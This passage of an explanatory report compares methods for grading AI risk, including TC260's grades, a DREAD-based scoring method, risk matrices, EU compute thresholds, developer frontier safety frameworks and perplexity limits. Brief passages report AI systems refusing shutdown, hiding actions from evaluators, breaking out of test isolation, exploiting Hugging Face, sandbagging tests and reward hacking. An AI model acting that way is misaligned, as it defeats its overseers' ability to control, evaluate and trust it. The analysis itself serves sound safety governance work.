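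Chinese companies may also meet a second scale. *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度* (宋, 2026), a Yicai business news article, describes an industry standard on AI risk management that took effect on 1 November 2026. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology wrote the standard with 22 universities, institutes and companies. The standard has four grades, from low to severe, based on the extent of the impact. A small financial loss to an organisation is low, while a halt to its key business or a leak of its key data is severe. Both examples are about harm to organisations. A wrong dose that killed one patient might not interrupt the hospital's business, so a grade on this scale cannot be converted directly into one of TC260's five.

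### A scoring method built on 523 cases

Jia and colleagues offer a fully worked-out alternative for language models. They built it from 523 cases from January 2021 to December 2024, including 210 from the United States and 143 from China. In 255 cases the model failed on its own, and in 268 someone attacked or misused it.

The method adapts DREAD, a Microsoft scheme for ranking software flaws, named after the initials of its five factors. Jia and colleagues thought an ordinary risk matrix gives too little guidance on judging severity and likelihood. But they also thought DREAD wrongly treats its factors as equally important and produces a total that is hard to turn into a grade. They therefore score each factor from 1 to 9, combine the scores into two numbers and look these up in a matrix.

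| Factor | Low score (1 to 3) | Middle score (above 3, up to 7) | High score (above 7, up to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | Slight and easy to repair | Marked, controllable, costly to repair | Severe, irreversible or widespread |
| Reproducibility | Hard to repeat reliably | Repeatable in certain conditions | Easy to repeat reliably |
| Exploitability | Needs an expert or large resources | Needs some specialist knowledge | Any ordinary user can do it |
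| Affected users | Isolated individuals | A particular, fairly large group | Most users, or a key group |
| Discoverability | Well hidden | Needs an audit or expert knowledge | Comes to light in ordinary use |

The two formulas are:

Severity = 0.6 × damage + 0.4 × affected users

Likelihood = 0.4 × reproducibility + 0.4 × exploitability + 0.2 × discoverability

A panel of experts set the weights by comparing the factors in pairs. They judged damage to be one and a half times as important as affected users, which gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4. They rated reproducibility and exploitability as equally important, and each as twice as important as discoverability. Jia and colleagues report that these judgements passed a consistency test. The severity judgements could not have failed it, because two factors allow only one comparison and there is no other for it to contradict. The weights could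 still be wrong even if all the judgements were consistent.

The assessor then finds the grade in this table.

| Severity | Likelihood above 7 | Likelihood above 3, up to 7 | Likelihood 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 7 | High | High | Medium |
| Above 3, up to 7 | Medium | Medium | Low |
| 1 to 3 | Low | Low | Low |

Jia and colleagues demonstrate the method on a search engine's chatbot that answered ten questions about each of the 50 most commonly prescribed drugs. They give damage a 9 because some answers could kill, and affected users a 9 because people worldwide use the search engine, so severity is 9. They give reproducibility a 7, exploitability an 8 because any patient can ask such a question, and discoverability a 6 because patients struggle to recognise a false answer. Likelihood is 2.8 + 3.2 + 1.2 = 7.2, and the grade is high.

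The evidence behind the damage score is weaker than it looks. Jia and colleagues write that 22 per cent of the answers could lead to severe harm or death, then a few lines later apply the same figure to the wrong answers only. In the original drug study, in the journal *BMJ Quality & Safety*, Andrikyan and colleagues asked experts to judge the possible harm of just 20 of the 500 answers, chosen because they looked inaccurate, incomplete or risky. The 22 per cent applies only to those 20, so it doesn't measure how often patients receive a dangerous answer.

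Correcting the figure does not change the grade. A single answer that could kill is enough for a damage score of 9. Even if reproducibility fell from 7 to the minimum of 1, likelihood would still be 4.8 and the grade would still be high. The method has three levels of likelihood, but the first two columns of the matrix contain the same grades, so any likelihood above 3 has the same effect.

The three factors in the likelihood formula measure how easily someone can produce the fault, not how often harm occurs. This makes sense for a flaw that attackers will look for, but an assessor can measure how often a model makes ordinary errors. A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer to one question in ten should get a higher likelihood score than one that does so once in ten thousand.

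### How a weighted average hides danger

In the severity formula, a low score on one factor can offset a high score on the other. A fault with damage 9 and affected users 1 has a severity of 5.4 + 0.4 = 5.8. A fault with damage 5 and affected users 7 has the same severity, 3 + 2.8 = 5.8. The first might be a wrong dose that kills one patient with a rare condition, and the second a billing error that is expensive to correct for thousands of patients.

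A risk can be high only if its severity exceeds 7. With damage at its maximum of 9, severity exceeds 7 only if the score for affected users is above 4. A lethal fault that affects isolated individuals can therefore never be high-risk, however often it occurs. If it is also difficult to reproduce, with a likelihood of 3 or less, its grade is low.

The formula contradicts grades that Jia and colleagues assign elsewhere in the same study. They list the leak of a medical record as a high risk, though they note that such leaks are usually random and hard to trigger. Suppose the leak of one patient's record scores 8 for damage, 1 for affected users and 2 for each of the other factors. Severity is then 5.2 and likelihood is 2, so the matrix gives a low grade.

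Discoverability causes another contradiction. The formula gives a well-hidden fault a low discoverability score, which lowers the likelihood and can lower the grade. This is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers have yet to find, but a hidden error is worse when the danger is that a patient believes false advice. Jia and colleagues recognise this when they write that hallucinations are severe partly because users can't easily detect them. An assessor should separately score how easily an attacker can find the fault and how easily a user or doctor can notice the error in time.

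The simplest fix is to count any risk with a damage score above 7 as severe, regardless of how many people it affects. The number affected could then raise the severity of a lesser harm but never lower that of a lethal one. The logic of the highest-grade rule is just as necessary inside this calculation, because if an assessor averages the factors before taking the highest result, the lethal risk may already look moderate.

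### How far assessors agree

Scoring is only useful if different assessors reach similar results. Jia and colleagues tested this on 100 cases with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. People working alone reached 0.74, and combining AI models with human experts raised kappa to 0.89. If raters would agree by chance in 40 per cent of cases, these kappas mean they actually agreed in about 84 and 93 per cent.

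In the combined procedure, six language models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, each analyse a case. Software compares their texts and accepts the version closest to the consensus. Three human experts review the case only if the models differ too much, and two more join them if they can't agree. If all six models make the same mistake, perhaps because they learned from similar data, no person checks it. The higher kappa shows that the labels are more consistent, which is useful, but they can still be wrong.

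The figures are also for the labels on the case cards. Jia and colleagues give no kappa for the final grades of high, medium and low, so the test does not show whether two people would give the drug chatbot the same five scores. Jia and colleagues also kept only high-confidence cards for the final collection, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

Jia and colleagues asked three independent experts to try the scheme on seven real applications. The risk categories covered more than 85 per cent of the risks found, and the experts classified more than 87 per cent correctly. But this tested only the classification, and they validated the grading by working through only the drug chatbot. A better test of the grading would have several people independently grade each of perhaps fifty applications of different kinds, then compare the grades with the harm that followed.

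Clearer descriptions of each severity level can help officials agree on how to score a case. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table* gives written examples of five levels of severity for different kinds of risk. For access to public services, an insignificant harm is a minor technical problem that causes brief inconvenience but doesn't stop anyone from using the service. Officials are more likely to agree on whether a case fits that description than on whether to score it 2 or 3.

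### The mathematical faults of risk matrices

Risk matrices have faults that better descriptions cannot fix. A matrix sorts continuous quantities into a few boxes, so very different risks can get the same grade. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

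An official example is the matrix for Australian government agencies in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*.

It combines five levels of severity with five of likelihood, which run from rare through unlikely, possible and likely to almost certain.

| Severity of the harm | Low risk if the harm is | Medium risk if it is | High risk if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | possible at most | likely or almost certain | (never high) |
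| Minor | unlikely at most | possible or more probable | (never high) |
| Moderate | rare | anything from unlikely to likely | almost certain |
| Major | (never low) | unlikely at most | possible or more probable |
| Severe | (never low) | rare | unlikely or more probable |

Eleven of the 25 combinations are medium. They include an insignificant harm that is almost certain, such as a form that always loads slowly, and a severe harm that is rare. An agency that handled its medium risks in the order they arrived might spend months on the slow form before it looked at the severe harm.

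A matrix can also rank two risks in the wrong order. Suppose that the matrix uses the boundaries of Jia and colleagues, and that expected harm is severity multiplied by likelihood.

| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Severity × likelihood | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.1 | 3.1 | 22 | High |
| B | 3 | 9 | 27 | Low |
| C | 7 | 9 | 63 | Medium |

Risk A has the highest grade and the smallest expected harm. Risk C has nearly three times the expected harm of A, but it falls just short of the boundary for severe harm.

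One reply is that these scores were never meant to be multiplied. A severity of 9 may stand for deaths and a severity of 3 for a nuisance, and the real difference is far more than threefold. If each extra point of likelihood doubled the frequency and each extra point of severity quadrupled the harm, every high risk in this matrix would be larger than every low one. The order of A and B would then be correct, but C would still be about fifty times as large as A. Careful boundaries can reduce such errors but can't eliminate them, because combinations with the same expected harm form a slanting line or a curve, while the edges of the boxes are horizontal and vertical.

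Cox's most serious warning is that a matrix can rank risks worse than chance when the more frequent risks tend to be less severe. AI risks often follow this pattern. Jia and colleagues found that a model's own errors tend to be frequent and cause low to moderate harm, while attacks are rarer and cause greater harm. An assessor should therefore be especially wary of how a matrix ranks everyday hallucinations against a rare attack.

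Defenders of matrices also argue that the realistic alternative is often unaided intuition. Few organisations have reliable probabilities for a new AI application, and a precise figure based on guesses can mislead people more than the word "unlikely". A matrix at least makes people write down their assumptions where others can challenge them. This is a good argument for using a matrix to sort a long list quickly, but not for relying on one when better evidence is available. The hospital in the earlier example knows that a second reading of each scan reduces missed tumours from fifty a year to five. Those numbers are far more useful than two boxes in a matrix, and the hospital should compare them directly with the cost of the radiologists' time.

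### Risks beyond the top of the scale

Jia and colleagues leave catastrophic risks out of their three grades. Their maximum score of 9 stands for the worst outcome they consider predictable and manageable. They describe catastrophic risks as having very low probability, enormous effects, complex causes and deep uncertainty, and recommend that specialists assess them separately.

The separation is sensible because no formula with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would be useful for assessing such events. But Jia and colleagues also justify the three grades by arguing that language models still run in controlled environments and behave predictably, which is out of date. TC260's Framework 3.0 refers to reports of models that refused to shut down, hid their actions from evaluators, or broke out of an isolated test and intruded into real outside systems.

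TC260's scale also has a fifth grade, extremely serious risk, which an assessor could not assign by converting the results of Jia and colleagues. Treating their "high" as grade 5 would put the drug chatbot beside threats to a whole country, while treating it as grade 4 would leave grade 5 permanently empty. It is better to ask separately, before any scoring, whether the application could plausibly contribute to mass deaths, a failure of essential services across a region, or an AI system that its operators can't stop. If the answer is yes or unclear, the assessor should refer the application to specialists. A low probability estimate should not cancel the referral, because such an estimate is mostly guesswork for an event that has never happened.

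### Combining a list with a score

The European and Chinese methods have different weaknesses. A companion chatbot that makes teenagers emotionally dependent may match none of the uses in Annex III, whereas TC260's draft standard has a domain for effects on what people think and believe. But an assessor who works for the chatbot's developer could score that dependence as mild, and an outsider would struggle to prove the score wrong. A developer would find it much harder to deny that its system ranks job applicants, which is a use covered by Annex III. China Briefing suggests that companies can reuse their European risk registers and monitoring in China, but warns them not to assume that the European and Chinese grades are equivalent.

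An organisation designing its own scheme can use a list to set a minimum grade and a score to raise it. A hospital might decide that any application able to change a patient's treatment starts at grade 3. The medication agent would start there and move up to 4 because of the invented doses. A supplier could not use optimistic scores to lower it to 2, and a new danger could still raise its grade before anyone amended the list. The minimum would sometimes be too strict, for example for software that only changes when a patient takes a vitamin tablet. The hospital could allow exceptions, provided someone outside the project approves each one and records the reason.

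Two people should score the application without seeing each other's results. If they differ by one grade, the hospital can use the higher grade until it has better evidence. A difference of two or more grades usually means they assumed different uses, numbers of patients or safeguards. They should agree on those facts before scoring again, because averaging their grades would produce one that neither believes.

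## Grading a general-purpose model by its capabilities

Methods for grading an application start from its use, but a newly trained general-purpose model may not have one yet. Customers such as a game studio, a bank or a hospital sign their contracts after the developer has finished the base model. If the developer releases it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify, the developer will never learn of most of its uses. But the model may already be able to help someone break into a power company's network, and that ability carries over to any product a customer builds with it.

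A model can also do harm before it has any customers. A thief could copy its parameters, and the developer's staff give it access to code and computers while they train and test it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed its research in August 2026 partly because its AI had exploited Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A grade for a finished application would have come too late to help in that case.

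Developers and regulators therefore measure the model itself. They can count the computation used in training, test for particular dangerous abilities, or track a single general score. A developer can estimate the computation before training starts and follow a general score during training, but can get most test results only once there is a model to test.

### Training compute

The EU AI Act uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a proxy for capability. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do once training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold for other reasons, such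 as a large number of business users. TC260 proposed a similar approach in Framework 1.0 but gave no figure.

A common rule of thumb for estimating the total is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six per parameter for each token.

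| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ | No |
| B | 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| C | 50 billion, out of 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | No |

Model C is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Putting all one trillion parameters into the formula would give 1.2 × 10²⁶, twenty times the correct figure.

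The formula leaves out everything after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Suppose model A's developer adds reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt tasks and rewards good attempts. If the model writes 3 trillion tokens of attempts, writing them takes about 2 operations per parameter per token and learning from them takes about 6. That adds 8 × 100 billion × 3 trillion = 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, and the total of 1.14 × 10²⁵ puts model A over the threshold. The Act counts these operations because its threshold covers cumulative compute, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. A developer who used only the formula would wrongly conclude that the presumption did not apply.

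The formula also omits some of the computation needed to relate distant parts of a long document. Neither the formula nor the Act's threshold accounts for a finished model spending longer reasoning about a question, even though this often improves its answers.

Even an exact count of training operations would be a rough guide to danger. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that training methods differ in how much ability they yield per operation, with reasoning training as the clearest case. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that new laws in several countries assumed more advanced AI would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* also describes a shift from pretraining to reinforcement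 learning after GPT-4.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's latest figures as showing large gains in pretraining since GPT-5.3, so the idea that pretraining had stalled is now out of date. But the objection to grading by compute still holds, because better data and methods let a developer get more ability from the same number of operations. Compute works best as a filter. It is easy to estimate and hard to dispute, so a regulator can use it to decide which developers must run expensive tests, then grade their models on the results.

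### Risk tiers in the EU Code of Practice

A developer whose model poses systemic risk can follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that it complies with the AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

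For each of these, the signatory defines a series of "systemic risk tiers". The tiers must be measurable and must describe what a model can do, although a company may add other measures, such as how often the model tends to misbehave. At least one tier must lie beyond what the current model has reached. For cyberattacks, a company might define these three:

- The model helps a beginner to use known attack tools.
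- The model finds new flaws in ordinary software when an expert guides it.
- The model breaks into a well-defended network without help.

If tests show that a model has reached the second of these, the company already has a description of what would be worse. Without an unreached tier, every future model would be graded at the top tier, however much more dangerous it was. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

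A tier alone doesn't determine whether a company may release a model. A company that signs the Code must explain how it uses its tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and if the risk isn't acceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it. Because each company writes its own tiers, two companies could in good faith place identical models in different tiers. The Code is closer to instructions for making a scale than to a scale like TC260's five grades. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, is the company's public summary of its approach under the Code, and it also serves as the safety framework that California law requires.

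### Four developers' thresholds

Company frameworks define tiers by capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model must receive stronger safeguards. The 8 July 2026 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a threshold for AI that speeds up research. A model crosses it if it can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier teams" in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself. The company currently tests for this only in AI research. It considers this field easier to assess than the others, and faster AI research could make all the other dangers arrive sooner.

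Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. If those people cost $500 million a year, models that did all their work for $2.5 billion would qualify. The threshold would also be met if AI began to make two years' normal progress in one, provided that automation was a plausible cause and further acceleration was likely. If developers normally increase the effective scale of training ninefold in a year, they would have to increase it about 81-fold to double that pace. Anthropic compares the new rate with the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models.

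A doubling is hard to confirm in time. Anthropic may need months of results to distinguish a lasting change from one unusually good model, and it then has to judge how much of the gain came from AI rather than new staff or more chips. The policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling it expects but has not yet observed, which helps only if someone is willing to make that prediction.

For models that cross the threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work, use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and test its models systematically for harmful tendencies. It also plans to publish risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. It recommends a higher standard for the whole industry, under which developers should make a strong argument that even attackers backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic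 does not promise to meet this standard if others don't, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. This is a real problem, but every other developer can give the same reason for not stopping.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds for each. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, while one with Critical capability could open new routes. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks through flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) of every severity against many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help, according to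 OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model also qualifies if, given a general goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish.

OpenAI combines its own tests with expert judgement. In early August 2026 it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. The company moved work on Astra into isolated environments with restricted network access, strengthened the protection of the model's parameters and paused activities that did not meet the new requirements. It also began to monitor all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by 1 September the company had gathered more evidence and decided that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

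OpenAI had to work out much of this response at short notice. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, the company had not described its tests in detail or specified what a Critical grade would require. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI reported that it had spent the preceding weeks defining and introducing stronger security requirements. It had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold. If the company had prepared the safeguards when it wrote the threshold, some of that training could have continued.

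Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The company runs early-warning tests with an alert threshold set to trigger before a model reaches the critical level. If a model reaches that level, the company must make a documented case, before general release, that its safeguards are adequate. The company also recommends security at about level 2 on a five-level scale by the RAND research institute, which is enough to stop most opportunistic professional thieves. It published three versions of the framework between May 2024 and September 2025, so anyone quoting a threshold should check for a newer version.

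Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety company, published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It gives China a method for grading models alongside TC260's method for grading applications. The framework has yellow lines, which are early warnings, and red lines, which mark intolerable risk. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and needs only routine monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, its developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

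The laboratory's researchers tested models on dangerous knowledge and laboratory procedures relevant to biological and chemical weapons. In their first test report, also from July 2025, they could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone. They said a firmer conclusion would need a detailed study of how an attacker might use the models. Besides knowing the procedure, an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill to make a weapon.

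### What a failed test shows

Several of these decisions depend on what a developer cannot rule out. Suppose a tester asks a model thirty times to break into a practice network. One success is enough to show that the model can do it, but if every attempt fails, the tester knows only that those prompts and tools were not enough in thirty attempts.

The number of attempts in a test matters because a short run of failures doesn't rule out a substantial success rate. If a model fails all *n* attempts, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its true success rate is about 3/*n*, which is nearly 10 per cent for thirty attempts. An attacker who made fifty attempts with a model that succeeded 10 per cent of the time would have a better than 99 per cent chance of getting in at least once.

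More attempts solve only part of the problem. An attacker may have better tools or more patience than the tester, and a month after the model's release someone may find a better way to prompt it. The model may also fail on purpose to conceal dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) warns that advanced systems might do this.

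A model's success on a test can also mislead, for example if the solution was in the training data or the practice network was far easier to enter than a real one. A tester can check for both problems by building a new network that is harder to enter. A failure is harder to check, because nobody can try every prompt and tool that might have turned it into a success.

Developers can respond by acting before a model reaches the dangerous level. Suppose experts think a model would be dangerous if it could complete 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. Suppose also that better tools have raised scores by up to 15 points in past repeat tests, and that new training adds about 10 points before the next test is due. The developer should then act at 60 − 15 − 10 = 35 per cent. The Code requires signatories to include a safety margin of this kind, which must allow for later improvements in the model,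 tests that didn't bring out its full ability, and safeguards that may work less well than expected.

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and the yellow lines in the Shanghai framework serve the same purpose. So does OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard, under which the company tightened security for Astra more than three weeks before it was sure of the grade. Margins cause false alarms, because some models that score 35 per cent would never have reached 60, and the developer will have slowed its work on them unnecessarily. A margin based on past gains can also be too small, because an ability may improve suddenly. Frequent testing during training helps with both problems, since less can change between tests and the margin can be narrower.

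### How the company frameworks score

Words such as "severe" give a developer wide discretion to decide that its model is below a threshold. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI examined how much the published frameworks of twelve companies commit them to do. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria and accompanied each score with quotations from the framework, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

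The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8 per cent. Combining the best score that any company achieved on each criterion gives a "peer ceiling" of 54 per cent.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
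| Governance | 20% | 75% |

All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would accept, often because their thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Most scored close to zero for plans to look for risks that nobody has yet identified.

This standard is open to dispute because it is adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to learn from accidents. A company could reasonably reply that nobody knows how to calculate the probability of an AI-assisted pandemic, so it is unfair to mark a framework down for lacking that figure. Anthropic similarly explains in its current policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

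This defence works better for some criteria than for others. In risk analysis, even the combined best practice reaches only 39 per cent, which suggests that some of the science needed is missing. But a company needs no new science to appoint a senior risk officer or have internal auditors check its decisions, yet the median score for having such an officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit.

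The peer ceiling shows that at least one company has made each commitment, but not that any company could keep all of them at once. If one company scored 80 for audit and 0 for testing, and another scored the reverse, their ceiling would be 80 even though each averaged 40. The study's independence is also open to question, because Siméon Campos, who co-wrote it, was the lead author of the risk framework from which the team took its criteria.

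Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored documents, and that a company may do more or less than it has written down. They checked whether commitments were present without judging their quality, and the scoring involved subjective judgement. The scores are for 2025 texts, so Anthropic's 34 per cent does not apply to its rewritten 2026 policy. The study is more useful for finding gaps than for ranking companies. A developer can look up a criterion on which it scored zero and read how a competitor has dealt with it.

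### Perplexity as a general score

Another difficulty in testing for dangerous abilities is that a new model can quickly become too good for the tests. In response, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November 2026 tracking general ability as well. His paper, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

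A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better for both measures. If a model always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens.

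OpenAI published the loss of its models on a collection of its own code. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the main values and the abilities that Pachocki associates with them. The perplexities in the second column follow from these losses if OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Abilities that came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
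| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to long-open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 2.0 | Further major advances, of unknown kinds |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit and move on to the next until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone, such as a successor to today's methods for monitoring a model's written reasoning. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, then called on 30 November for agreed limits on superintelligence and safeguards before each step up.

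Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute because it falls when a developer finds a way to teach a model more with the same number of operations. A developer can also measure perplexity repeatedly during training, and so could stop a run before the model crossed a limit.

But a falling loss doesn't show which dangers are growing. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A model that reaches a loss of 0.70 might gain a new skill in biology, in hacking or in neither, and each case would call for different safeguards. Pachocki acknowledges this, and also that nobody knows how low the loss can go. A limit that seems to allow only a small improvement could therefore allow a very large one. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible loss were 0.65,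 but only a sixth if it were 0.40.

Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because each measures it on its own data and splits text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 300. If one splits the file into 300 tokens and the other into 250 longer ones, their average losses per token are 1.0 and 1.2. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have adjusted its figures. Calculating loss per character on a shared set of test files would remove most of the problem.

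### Objections to a perplexity limit

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The paper gives the company's own loss figures. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss, and points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports Anthropic's concerns that a limit on pretraining would give developers an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning and time to find better ways to train models.

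Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. Lorica cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that have about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A grader who relied on loss would have given both models the same grade.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the size of this gap for open-weight reasoning models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, models with the same perplexity improved 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight models did overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the leading closed models behave similarly, a fixed limit on perplexity would roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure transfers so directly, and the reduction could well be smaller, because developers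 who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

Developers could also game a limit by making a model look worse at prediction than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives the letter a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, and the model passes any limit. Auditors would notice this at once, but a developer could also train for a slightly different objective or choose data that raises the loss without much effect on useful skills. To detect this, auditors would need to see the training methods and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to reveal what it can do.

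The push towards reinforcement learning matters because the method has its own safety problems. A model can learn to earn a high reward without doing what its developers wanted, for instance by exploiting a fault in the software that marks its work. If a limit made developers rely more on such training, they could produce models that score no better at prediction but are harder to trust.

If developers spent the time finding better training methods, they could apply them all when the limit was lifted. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang, and suggest restricting research on such methods as well. They still favour a perplexity limit, although they think other ways of slowing AI would be better. In their view, the delay would be worthwhile unless the harm from the later surge outweighed the benefit of the extra time. They also think developers could amend a flawed standard once they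 had one. They would want a neutral third party to judge compliance, which Pachocki's proposal does not provide for.

Perplexity is more useful for deciding when to test a model than for grading it. A developer could repeat its tests for dangerous abilities each time the loss falls by a fixed amount, such as 0.02. It could also repeat them after each major round of reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without changing the loss.

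## Attaching duties to each grade

A grade matters only if it changes what someone has to do. AI companies tie their capability thresholds to safeguards for the model itself. TC260's general guide of January 2026 sets out duties for AI applications in China, from planning to retirement. The guide is a consultation draft, so a company should check for a final version before quoting it in a contract.

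### Matching the supplier to the grade

During planning, an organisation asks whether it needs the AI at all, then identifies the risks and assigns the application one of the five grades. It lists every builder and operator involved and assesses the maturity of each, meaning how reliably they carry out their AI security work. Any builder or operator whose maturity level is below the application's grade has to improve or be replaced.

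A builder designs, tests or installs the system, and an operator runs and monitors it. A hospital that runs purchased software is an operator, so it needs its own maturity rating. The rule doesn't cover companies that only supply data, so an unrated firm could sell poisoned medical records for training. The builder therefore has to check the data.

TC260 refers to a national standard for AI security maturity but doesn't give the standard's number. An older data security standard, GB/T 37988, suggests what the levels could mean. At level 3 an organisation has defined procedures that all its teams follow, and at level 4 it also measures how well they work. For example, a level 3 supplier might have a written rule that engineers repair serious flaws within a week. A level 4 supplier would also know that its engineers met that deadline in 94 per cent of cases last year.

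The rule is simple, but it compares two scales that measure different things. TC260 offers no evidence that level 4 procedures are good enough for a grade 4 risk. Even a mature organisation can make a bad product. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says in its *AI Security Maturity Model* that its levels don't measure the maturity of any single AI project.

One way to fill this gap is to rate the product too. 新华网's *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (2026) describes five security levels for AI assistants, from basic protection at L1 to defence against the most persistent attackers at L5. Buyers choose a level to suit the risk of their setting. A higher level means stronger protection, unlike the application grades, where a higher number means more danger.

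The maturity rule becomes harder to satisfy as more organisations take part. If half of all suppliers were at level 4 or above and an application needed four suppliers, only one in sixteen randomly chosen combinations would qualify. Hospitals might then turn to a few large companies that do everything themselves.

### A triage assistant at grade 4

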